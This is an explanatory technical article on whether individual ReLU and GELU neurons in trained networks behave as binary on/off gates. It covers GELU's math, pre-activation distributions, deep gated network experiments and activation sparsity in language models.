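# Interpreting individual neurons in ReLU and GELU networks as binary gating units

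## What it would mean for a ReLU or GELU neuron to be an on/off gate

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set in training, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function, called its activation function, to the total. In the first such models, which McCulloch and Pitts proposed in 1943, this was a step function, which output 1 when the total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise, so each neuron worked as an on/off switch.

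The step function passes on only one bit about the total. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), that is too little for signals to get through many layers or for training to succeed. Deep networks instead use successors such as ReLU (rectified linear unit) and GELU (Gaussian error linear unit). Both output roughly zero when the total is clearly negative and roughly the total itself when it is clearly positive, so they still resemble switches that block a signal or let it through. Some researchers therefore read the neurons of trained networks as gates, each of which opens when some condition holds. If they are right, a person could rewrite a layer's few million unlabelled numbers as a list of if-then rules. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives simplified rules of this kind for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters.

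### The parts of an MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). In GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 coordinates.

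An MLP layer multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies an activation function σ to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

A neuron is one coordinate of the middle step. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. The neuron's input weights w (one row of W_in) and its bias b give the pre-activation, z = w·x + b, and σ(z) is the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies the activation by the neuron's output weights, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds the product to the residual stream, so the neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studies both the input weights, which determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights, which determine what it does downstream.

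The activation function is the layer's only nonlinear part. Without it, the two matrices would merge into one and the layer would compute Ax + b (Balogh, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, 2026). Llama, Gemma and Qwen use a gated variant, in which each neuron multiplies one weighted sum by an activation function of another (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026).

To find out what depends on a neuron, researchers ablate it, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its mean over a dataset, and see what changes. Zero is the off state of a ReLU neuron, but for a neuron that is nearly always on, zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training. Arora and colleagues warn of this and use the mean in their main experiments. Researchers usually measure damage to a language model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, where lower is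 better. In *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, Rossi (2026) trained a small character-level model with a loss of 1.5475 and hence a perplexity of 4.70, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 4.7 characters.

### ReLU: a gate times a signal

ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) = 1[z > 0] · z

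The factor 1[z > 0] equals 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes the ReLU function as an on/off switch multiplied by the pre-activation. "A binary gate times a continuous signal" is therefore an exact description of every ReLU neuron, even in an untrained network with random weights, so no experiment could refute it. Anyone who reports as a finding that a trained network's neurons are gates must mean something more, perhaps that a person can name the condition z > 0 stands for, that the size of the signal hardly matters, or that something later in the network depends on whether the gate is open.

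In a ReLU neuron, unlike a GELU neuron, multiplying the pre-activation z by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so dividing the output weights by that number cancels the change. A ReLU neuron with pre-activations around 0.01 is therefore as much of a gate as one with pre-activations around 100.

### GELU: an average over many gates

GELU multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 in place of the switch:

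GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, arrived at the formula by modifying dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. In their version, a random mask keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with 0, so the average output is Φ(z)·z + (1 − Φ(z))·0 = zΦ(z). They also trained networks on handwritten digits and on speech with the random mask as the only nonlinearity, and found them competitive.

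Rossi adds an account of where the mask might come from. Suppose the neuron has a threshold T, drawn anew each time from the standard normal distribution, and passes z only if T is at most z. This is a hard gate with an uncertain threshold, and its average output is

E[ z · 1[T ≤ z] ] = z · P(T ≤ z) = z · Φ(z)

Fixing the threshold at zero gives ReLU, and drawing it from the logistic distribution gives SiLU (also called Swish), an activation function closely related to GELU.

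The derivation shows that GELU gives the average output of many hard gates, but not that a GELU neuron is itself a hard gate, because a working network never samples T. At z = 0.5, the neuron passes 69% of its input every time, rather than all of its input 69% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel drew the same contrast when they introduced GELU, saying that ReLU gates an input by its sign while GELU weights it by its value.

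| z | Φ(z), the share passed | ReLU(z) | GELU(z) | ReLU(z) − GELU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| −0.75 | 0.227 | 0 | −0.170 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 2 | 1.954 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 3 | 2.996 | 0.004 |

GELU is slightly negative for every negative z. Its lowest value is about −0.17, at z ≈ −0.75, which *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) finds by setting the slope to zero. To the left of that point the function climbs back towards zero. The whole difference from ReLU fits in one expression:

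ReLU(z) − GELU(z) = |z| · Φ(−|z|)

ReLU exceeds GELU by z − zΦ(z) = zΦ(−z) for positive z and by −zΦ(z) for negative z. Both equal |z|Φ(−|z|), so the gap is the same at z and −z. It never exceeds 0.17 and shrinks quickly toward zero as |z| becomes large. It also stays below the normal density, e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), which is 0.0044 at |z| = 3. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) derives this bound for positive inputs, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) derives it for negative ones.

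Close to zero the picture is different. There the function is approximately

GELU(z) ≈ z/2 + z²/√(2π)

and the first term dominates. At z = 0.1 the output is 0.054, little more than half the input. A neuron in this range is neither shut nor open, and "half open" is misleading too if it suggests that the neuron is on its way from one state to the other. It may spend its whole working life there, multiplying by a half.

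Calling a GELU neuron "on" therefore requires a threshold. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh counts a neuron as on when its activation exceeds 0.1. A GELU neuron reaches that level at z ≈ 0.18, where it passes only 57% of its input. A count of "on" neurons at this threshold will include many whose gates are barely more open than at z = 0, where the gate is half open.

### Why the scale of the pre-activations matters

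Whether a GELU neuron acts like a gate thus depends on where its pre-activations fall, and the formula is silent on that. Take |z| = 2 as the edge of the transition, since beyond it GELU differs from ReLU by less than 0.05. Suppose also that a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution. The shares are then a matter of arithmetic:

| Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Below −2 (shut) | Between −2 and 2 | Above 2 (open) |
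|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 0 | 5 | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| −3 | 1 | 84% | 16% | almost 0% |
| −3 | 5 | 58% | 26% | 16% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the neuron in the top row is in transition on nearly every input. The neuron below it has the same activation function but is clearly shut or open on more than two thirds of inputs. With ReLU, either neuron would be on for half of the inputs. Multiplying z by 5 and dividing the output weights by 5 doesn't change the function a ReLU neuron computes, but it changes a GELU neuron's function from zΦ(z) to zΦ(5z), which makes the gate five times as sharp.

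Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the standard normal distribution because neuron inputs tend to be roughly normally distributed, especially with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales them during training. If inputs do follow this distribution, the typical neuron falls in the top row of the table, where GELU is least like a gate.

Swish makes the dependence on scale explicit. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, define it as z·sigmoid(βz), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At β = 0 this is the straight line z/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. When they let an image classifier learn β, the values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, so training had not driven the neurons towards hard gates. But *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) points out that a gate's sharpness depends on β multiplied by the scale of the input, so a network can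 also sharpen its gates by making its pre-activations larger.

Rossi measured the share of pre-activations that fall where the gate is shut, open or in between, using a relative of GELU whose random threshold is uniform between −1.25 and 1.25. The gate is fully shut below that range and fully open above it, and the range's width is chosen to match GELU's curvature at zero. In five small networks, two for images and three for text, between 79% and 95% of pre-activations fell inside the transition range, and at most 2.3% were in the fully open region. When the width could change during training, it narrowed to between 0.70 and 1.02 in the text models, and most pre-activations still fell inside the range. The gate picture is therefore mostly wrong for these networks. However, they have at most six layers, and the shares are pooled across all neurons, so a minority of neurons could still be sharp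 gates.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, recording pre-activations over 100 million tokens. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their test. These "universal" neurons usually have negative pre-activations and occasionally very large positive ones, as a detector for something rare would. The other neurons typically have the skew and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of a normal distribution. A distribution of that shape has a single peak and no gap that would naturally separate off from on, though it may be wide enough that few values fall in the transition between them.

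The normal distribution is only a rough guide to pre-activations. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, across the 3,072 neurons of a layer at single token positions in a GPT-style model. The median was 0.51 over all blocks, but values in the first block ran from 29 to 79. The shape also depends on the activation function, so a histogram from one network can't be assumed to hold for another. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) describes language models of 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch with four activation functions, from SiLU to ReLU. Their pre-activations began with identical distributions and drifted apart during training, and the sharper the activation function, the more tightly they gathered around zero.

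### Three meanings of "near-linear"

Much of the writing on this subject calls neurons or layers near-linear, and the word covers situations with different consequences for the gate reading.

A neuron may be always on. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation z stays well above 2, its output is almost exactly z, so the gate never closes. A GELU neuron can also be nearly linear because z stays close to zero, where the output is about z/2. In that case, the neuron doesn't act as a gate. ReLU has no such near-linear range around zero, because its kink there is equally sharp at every scale.

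The word can also describe a whole layer. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh fitted a single linear map to the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer, put the map in the layer's place and measured the perplexity. For the cheapest layer of GPT-2 Medium the cost was 1.6%. It is tempting to conclude that the neurons in such a layer hardly ever switch. A two-neuron example shows why that does not follow:

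ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

When two ReLU neurons have pre-activations z and −z, each is a perfect gate, and one opens as the other closes whenever z changes sign. Subtracting the second neuron's output from the first's gives exactly z, so their combined output is linear. The same is true of GELU, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. A layer made of such pairs can therefore compute the same function as a single matrix, even though its neurons switch constantly.

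### Features that do not line up with neurons

Even a sharp gate may open on a condition that nobody can put into words. The main reason to expect this is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons, so the features share neurons.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. One ReLU reads h and another reads −h. Together they recover both features correctly unless both are present, in which case h is zero and both seem absent. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on one input in 10,000. Each ReLU then accounts for 99% of the variance of its feature, while the best linear readout accounts for half. In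 this example, the on/off behaviour removes the interference that sharing creates.

The same sharing makes it hard to say what a neuron responds to. A neuron whose input weights overlap with several features may turn on for any of them, so its condition for turning on becomes "French text, or a closing bracket, or a chemical formula". Such neurons are called polysemantic. Many researchers have therefore stopped analyzing single neurons and instead train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set.

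Arora and colleagues found that this retreat from individual neurons may have gone too far. They studied subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". With every other MLP neuron fixed at its mean activation, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The researchers needed about as many units when they used sparse autoencoders. This is good evidence that individual neurons are reasonable units to study, but the experiment did not test whether they are binary, because the chosen neurons kept their full range of activations.

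### Four claims and how to test them

The statement that a neuron is a binary gate can carry four claims beyond the formula, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | What it says | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Two-regime | The neuron's pre-activations mostly lie where its activation function is close to zero or close to the identity | A histogram of z over many inputs |
| Binarisation | Replacing its activation with one of two fixed values leaves the network's behaviour nearly unchanged | Substitution: run the network on the two values and compare |
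| Predicate | The inputs that turn it on are those that meet a condition a person can state | A classification score for the stated condition |
| Routing | Whether it is on causes later computation to take a different course | Intervention: force it on or off and follow the effects |

The two-regime claim is true of ReLU by definition, so it is informative only for GELU and other smooth functions. It also leaves open how much the activation varies when the neuron is on. A neuron whose pre-activation is −5 on most inputs and anywhere between 3 and 30 on the rest fits the claim, yet a fixed "on" value would erase a tenfold variation that later layers may use. The binarisation claim is about whether that variation matters, and only tests on the network itself can establish this. If a separate classifier trained on two-valued activations does as well as one trained on the full values, that shows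 what information the two values contain, but not that the network could run on them. Replacing one neuron out of 3,072 is also a weak test, since most single neurons could take almost any value without much harm.

The predicate claim needs both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the neuron's "on" inputs that meet the stated condition, and recall is the share of inputs meeting the condition for which the neuron is on. A neuron that is on for every French sentence, an equal number of Spanish ones, and nothing else has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 as a French detector. Both numbers depend on the threshold for "on".

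None of these three claims implies the routing claim. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 5 on French text and −5 on everything else, and all its output weights are zero. Its histogram has two spikes far from the transition. It passes the substitution test, because replacing its activation with two fixed values doesn't change the network's output. Its score for "French text" is perfect. But forcing the neuron on or off has no effect either, because with zero output weights its activation never reaches the rest of the network.

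Trained networks contain milder versions of this neuron. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose state closely tracks how much that layer contributes to the prediction. Setting the neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) also tests activation and causal effect separately. One mode checks whether a neuron activates on the text that an explanation picks out, and another checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Shi and colleagues similarly grade evidence about features, with separate levels for reading a feature off the activations, substituting a reconstruction, and changing behaviour by intervening.

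Even if ablating a neuron raises perplexity, that is not enough to establish routing. An MLP layer has no branch instruction, so all of its neurons compute on every token, and a neuron that is on only adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Zeroing a neuron that is always on can do great damage, even though such a neuron never switches anything. To count as routing, switching the neuron between off and on must affect later layers in a way that changing the size of its activation while it stays on does not. An experimenter can check this by forcing the neuron off where it was on, forcing it on where it was off, and, for comparison, halving or doubling its activation where it was already on. If the effect grows in proportion to the activation, the neuron is acting as a graded signal rather than a gate.

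## Networks whose on/off pattern is separated from their weights

A single neuron's gate only adds or withholds one vector, but together the gates of a ReLU network determine which linear function the network applies to its input. This is the strongest theoretical case for describing networks in terms of gates. Researchers have tested this idea by building networks in which one set of weights produces the on/off pattern and another processes the signal.

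### One linear function for each on/off pattern

For a given on/off pattern, a ReLU network's layers reduce to multiplying the input by one matrix and adding one bias vector. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region it computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable on/off patterns, but far fewer occur. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) cites a proof that the number of regions in a randomly initialised network grows only polynomially with its size. It also cites experiments in which training did not change that number drastically.

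Theorists use the piecewise-linear view to study training. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) treats a ReLU network as linear while its gates stay the same on the training examples. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the on/off patterns tend to settle earlier in training than the weights, which keep changing while the patterns stay nearly fixed. For transformers, the paper tracks only the MLP layers because attention is not piecewise linear, so a transformer would still be nonlinear if every MLP gate were frozen.

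### Paths through a small network

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, rewrite a ReLU network so that gates and weights appear as separate factors. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. Its activity A is the product of the gates along it, so A is 1 if all of them are open and 0 otherwise. Its value v is the product of the weights along it. Without biases, the output is a sum over all paths p:

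output(x) = Σ_p [ x(p) · A(x, p) ] · v(p)

Here x(p) is the input coordinate where the path starts. The term in square brackets is the neural path feature, which contains the input and the gates. The neural path value, v(p), contains only weights. The output is the inner product of the features and values over all paths.

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden neurons, A with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and B with pre-activation x₁ + x₂. The output is twice A's activation plus B's. There are four paths:

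| Path | Value | Feature for input (3, 1) | Feature for input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A → output | 1 × 2 = 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ → A → output | −1 × 2 = −2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ → B → output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ → B → output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input (3, 1), both neurons are on and the output is 6 − 2 + 3 + 1 = 8. For (1, 3), A has a pre-activation of −2 and is off, so only B's paths count and the output is 1 + 3 = 4. The network computes 3x₁ − x₂ when both neurons are on and x₁ + x₂ when only B is on. Turning A off reduces the effect of x₁ on the output from 3 per unit to 1, although no weight has changed.

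Like the factorisation of a single ReLU, this formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds in untrained networks too. A version also holds for GELU, with Φ(z) as the gate. A path's activity is then a product of fractions, so no path closes completely and the network no longer has a finite list of linear functions. The formula does not make a network easier to interpret. One network that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on images of handwritten digits has 512 gates but about 210 billion paths to each output.

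### Keeping the gates and retraining the weights

Lakshminarayanan and Singh built deep gated networks to measure how much of what a network learns is in its gates. Each deep gated network consists of two networks with the same architecture. The gating network receives the image, and its neurons' on/off states are the gates. The weight network computes its own weighted sums and multiplies each by the corresponding gate.

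One condition used a trained ReLU network, frozen, as the gating network and trained a new weight network from random starting weights. Another kept the gating network at its random initial weights. Random gates still depend on the image, since a random weighted sum is positive for some images and negative for others, but they have not been trained on the task.

The table gives test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) for networks trained with two standard algorithms, SGD and Adam. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network was closed by learned gates.

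| Network | Random gates | Learned gates, new weights | Ordinary ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
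| CIFAR-10, convolutional with average pooling, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. This describes the networks with average pooling well, but it is too strong for the convolutional network without pooling trained by SGD, where learned gates closed only half the gap. Much of the accuracy also doesn't require learned gates, since random gates reach 67% on a ten-class problem where guessing gives 10%.

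The gates improve gradually during training. A new weight network reached about 72% using gates taken from a network after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), and 79.43% using gates taken after 60.

These experiments do not establish the binarisation claim, because the weight network still passes continuous signals and was trained from scratch to use the gates. In a follow-up that came closer, *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) gave the weight network a constant input of 1 instead of the image, so that information about the image could reach the output only through the gates. Accuracy hardly changed. However, the gates were not strictly binary, because Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a steep sigmoid to make them trainable. This sigmoid is about 0.73 at a pre-activation of 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.5, so the gates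 could also transmit some information about the size of the pre-activation.

In the same work they applied the gates of a network with four convolutional layers to the weight network in the wrong order, for instance using the first layer's gates in the third layer. They trained and tested a network for each of the 24 possible orders and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer's on/off pattern depends on the pattern in the layer before, at least for the weight network.

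Their theory explains why the order doesn't matter, and also why good accuracy says little about individual gates. If the gates are fixed and the weight network is extremely wide, training it amounts to predicting by similarity to the training examples. The similarity between two inputs x and x′, called the neural path kernel, is

K(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ · n₁(x, x′) · n₂(x, x′) · …

where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product of the inputs and n_l is the number of neurons in layer l that are on for both. In the small network above, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) have an inner product of 6 and share one open gate, so K = 6. Multiplying their path features together and adding up gives the same number. In a deeper network the product sharpens differences: if two inputs share half their open gates in each of four layers, they share only one sixteenth of their active paths.

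The formula depends only on how many gates each pair of inputs shares. Two sets of gates with the same counts for every pair would give the same predictions in this limit, even if a person could state a condition for every gate in one set and for none in the other. The joint pattern can therefore contain most of what a network has learned even when no single gate has a readable condition.

### Gates with weights of their own

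In a ReLU neuron, the same weights decide whether the gate is open and how large the signal is. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, separated these roles in a unit they call GaLU (gated linear unit):

GaLU(x) = 1[u·x ≥ 0] · (w·x)

When u = w, this is a ReLU neuron, which always passes a small positive signal when its gate has only just opened. If u and w differ, the signal can be large or negative as soon as the gate opens.

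Gradient descent can't train the gating weights u, because a tiny change in u almost never flips the gate and so almost never changes the output. Fiat and colleagues left u at its random starting values and trained only the linear weights w. Once each output weight is merged into w, a network with one hidden layer of these units is linear in its trainable weights, so finding the best weights is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum.

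Random gates did surprisingly well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, where ReLU networks were only slightly more accurate. When memorising random data with too few neurons, a GaLU network needed twice as many neurons as a ReLU network to reach the same error. These results count against the claim that the gates hold everything. They are compatible with those of Lakshminarayanan and Singh, who also found a gap of only about two percentage points on MNIST but 13 on CIFAR-10 with average pooling, so how much a network gains by learning its gates depends on the task.

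*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses gates of this kind to study ReLU networks, and gives a classical limit on how many on/off patterns one gate can produce. Over ten data points, a gate with two inputs and no bias can produce at most 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns, because its boundary is a straight line through the origin and it can only separate the points on one side from those on the other.

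This limit does not apply to gates in later layers of a ReLU network, because their inputs are the outputs of earlier gates. Lorik and colleagues construct a small network with a single input in which one path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but not in between. They prefer the deep linearly gated network, which Lakshminarayanan and Singh introduced in 2021. Its gating network has no activation functions, so every gate, whatever its layer, opens on one side of a flat boundary in the input space. A path is active only where all its gates' half-spaces overlap.

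Lorik and colleagues compared the designs on CIFAR-10, using small networks with five convolutional layers of 26 filters each:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.3% | 72.17% |
| Linearly gated | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| Linearly gated, constant input to the weight network | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| Linear, no gates | 42.3% | 40.79% |

Gates account for more than 30 percentage points here, and simple gates are enough to match ReLU on test images, though not in larger networks. With ResNet-110, a much deeper image classifier, the ReLU version reached 94% on CIFAR-10 and the linearly gated version 89%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reached 73% and 67%. In their own comparison, Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that a gating network with ReLUs came within about 3% of the standard network, while the linear one fell much further behind. The stronger networks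 therefore seem to benefit from gates with conditions more complex than half-spaces, and such gates are harder to describe.

Even a half-space is simple only in the mathematical sense. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is the condition that a weighted sum of up to 3,072 numbers is positive, which is precise but seldom something a person could put into words. Half-spaces are easier to describe in two dimensions. Lorik and colleagues trained a linearly gated network on points on a circle, where the target varied slowly over the upper half and quickly over the lower half. Many neurons, especially in the last layer, came to open on roughly the upper half. Most of the gates were therefore used on the easier half of the problem, where they were least necessary.

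It may be common for many neurons to share a condition. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies trained networks with one hidden layer and groups neurons whose input weights and biases point in the same direction into one "effective neuron". It proves that each effective neuron has a different on/off pattern over the training inputs. A list of a network's gates could therefore be much shorter than a list of its neurons, though the patterns may not be describable.

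### Neurons that serve several contexts

The condition that opens a gate can also be easy to state but misleading about what the neuron does. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) show this with gated deep linear networks, in which gates chosen by the researcher switch linear pathways on and off for each input. Any ReLU network can be converted into an equivalent gated deep linear network by copying its gates neuron by neuron. The equivalent is useful only if it needs just a few pathways, each representing a whole group of neurons.

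In their main task, a network receives an item and one of three contexts, each coded as a single 1 among zeros, and must output the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. The researchers found no neurons that were on in only one context. A gated network with four pathways matched the ReLU network throughout training. One pathway was always on, and each of the other three was on in two of the three contexts. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was on in all contexts but one.

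These gates satisfy the predicate claim, because "any context except the third" is a readable condition. But each pathway produces outputs for the properties of all three contexts, including some that are wrong for the current context, and the other pathways cancel the errors. So a researcher who knows when a neuron is on still can't tell what it contributes without also knowing what the other neurons are doing.

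Jarvis and colleagues attribute this arrangement to learning speed. A pathway open on more examples receives a stronger training signal and reduces the error sooner. They prove that no other arrangement of gates available to the network reproduces its loss curve, and that the alternatives learn more slowly.

Part of the proof shows that no neuron in the first hidden layer can be on only for item 1 in context 1 and item 2 in context 2. Each neuron in this layer has a pre-activation of a + c, where a depends only on the item and c only on the context. If a neuron is on for both combinations, their pre-activations add up to a positive number, a₁ + c₁ + a₂ + c₂. Item 1 in context 2 and item 2 in context 1 give the same total, so the neuron must also be on for at least one of them.

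A second hidden layer removes this restriction, but the context-dependent pathways were still on in two of the three contexts. Every neuron in the first layer was on for every input, so that layer did no gating.

The result adds a second explanation for polysemantic neurons, besides the shortage of neurons that leads to superposition. These networks had enough neurons to use separate ones for each context, but they still used the same neurons in several contexts. However, the task is small and artificial. Jarvis and colleagues also point out that their method offers little insight when a network needs many pathways, which may well be the case for language models.

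### A language-model layer with an explicit choice of neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built the separation into a language model. In place of each MLP layer, the model has a large pool of neurons without activation functions and a small gating network that gives each neuron a score. Only the neurons with the highest scores are used, eight at a time in each of several parallel channels. For one channel, the output is

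output(x) = Σ g_i · (w_i · x) · v_i, summed over the eight chosen neurons

where g_i is the neuron's score, w_i its input weights and v_i its output weights. Once the gating network has chosen and weighted the neurons, the layer is linear. In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of these layers' parameters.

In models with 1.2 billion parameters, Schug tested whether the neurons needed their own activation function. Perplexity was 18.19 without one and rose to 21.09 with ReLU, 20.84 with GELU and 20.64 with Swish. With the neurons chosen elsewhere, adding a second gate inside each one made the models worse. Each neuron is either chosen or not, but the chosen neurons are not binary, because both the score g_i and the signal w_i · x vary in size.

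Since the gating pattern is explicit, Schug could study it without training a sparse autoencoder or another auxiliary model. In a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, tokens with similar patterns often had similar roles. Character names formed one cluster, with pronouns nearby, and punctuation marks formed others. Some of the patterns most similar to that of "dog" belonged to other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning. These findings are again about joint patterns, and Schug does not specify the conditions under which a single neuron turns on.

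Schug also tested whether the patterns affect what the model predicts. He collected pairs of nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, as in "The turtle was slow". While the model processed one noun, he replaced the gating scores with those from a sentence about another noun, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was moderate. It was larger when he swapped the scores at the noun than at the word just before the adjective, and larger when he swapped them in all four layers than in any one layer.

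This is closer to evidence for routing than anything from the image classifiers, because the gates changed while the weights and text stayed the same. But the swap changed both which neurons were chosen and the sizes of their scores. A test of the choice alone would use the neurons chosen for the other noun but give them scores of the original sizes.

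## How often neurons are on in language models that use ReLU

Unlike Schug's model, most language models have no separate network that chooses their neurons. But in a model with ordinary ReLU neurons, "off" means an output of exactly zero, so researchers can count the neurons that are on for each token without picking a threshold. Often fewer than one in ten are on. A low firing rate alone is poor evidence that a neuron responds to something specific.

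### Firing rates in trained models

Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the neurons that were on in T5-Base, a text model from Google, and in ViT-B16, an image classifier whose GELUs they had replaced with ReLUs. On average, 3.0% of neurons were on in T5-Base and 6.3% in ViT-B16. Each layer of T5-Base has 3,072 neurons, so an average of about 92 per layer were on for each token. Before training, the share was about 50%, since random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. Larger models had a smaller share of their neurons on. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of neurons that were on but raised the number.

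Several newer language models use squared ReLU, max(z, 0)², which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of activations that were zero in two of them. In a transformer with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 92.7% and stayed above 91% in each of 256 batches of text. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (Haziza, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that 84% to 98% of activations were zero, depending on the layer, in a model with 7 billion parameters.

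Gated layers can be sparse too. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU on the gates. On average, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer (16%) were on for each token. Adding a small penalty on the size of the activations during training cut this to fewer than 30, with almost no loss in performance.

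These averages cover very different neurons and tokens. In the first layer of T5-Base, a few neurons were on for about half of all tokens, while 93.5% were on for less than a tenth of them. Haziza and colleagues describe neurons that are on about 80% of the time. Others may be off for 99% of tokens but on for ten in a row, as one would expect if the condition for being on concerned a passage rather than a single word. In the penalised model of Cetin and colleagues, the fewest neurons were on for tokens such as "doesn" and "gov", which make the next token easy to guess, and the most were on for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" and for the first few tokens of a text.

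### Sparsity without anything to detect

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity comes from structure in the data. They trained the image classifier with a random label for every image, and then with random pixels in place of every image. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were on. In a third test, they gave the model a new random image with a random label each time, so it had nothing to learn and could not memorise its examples. Some middle layers had 10% to 20% of their neurons on, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

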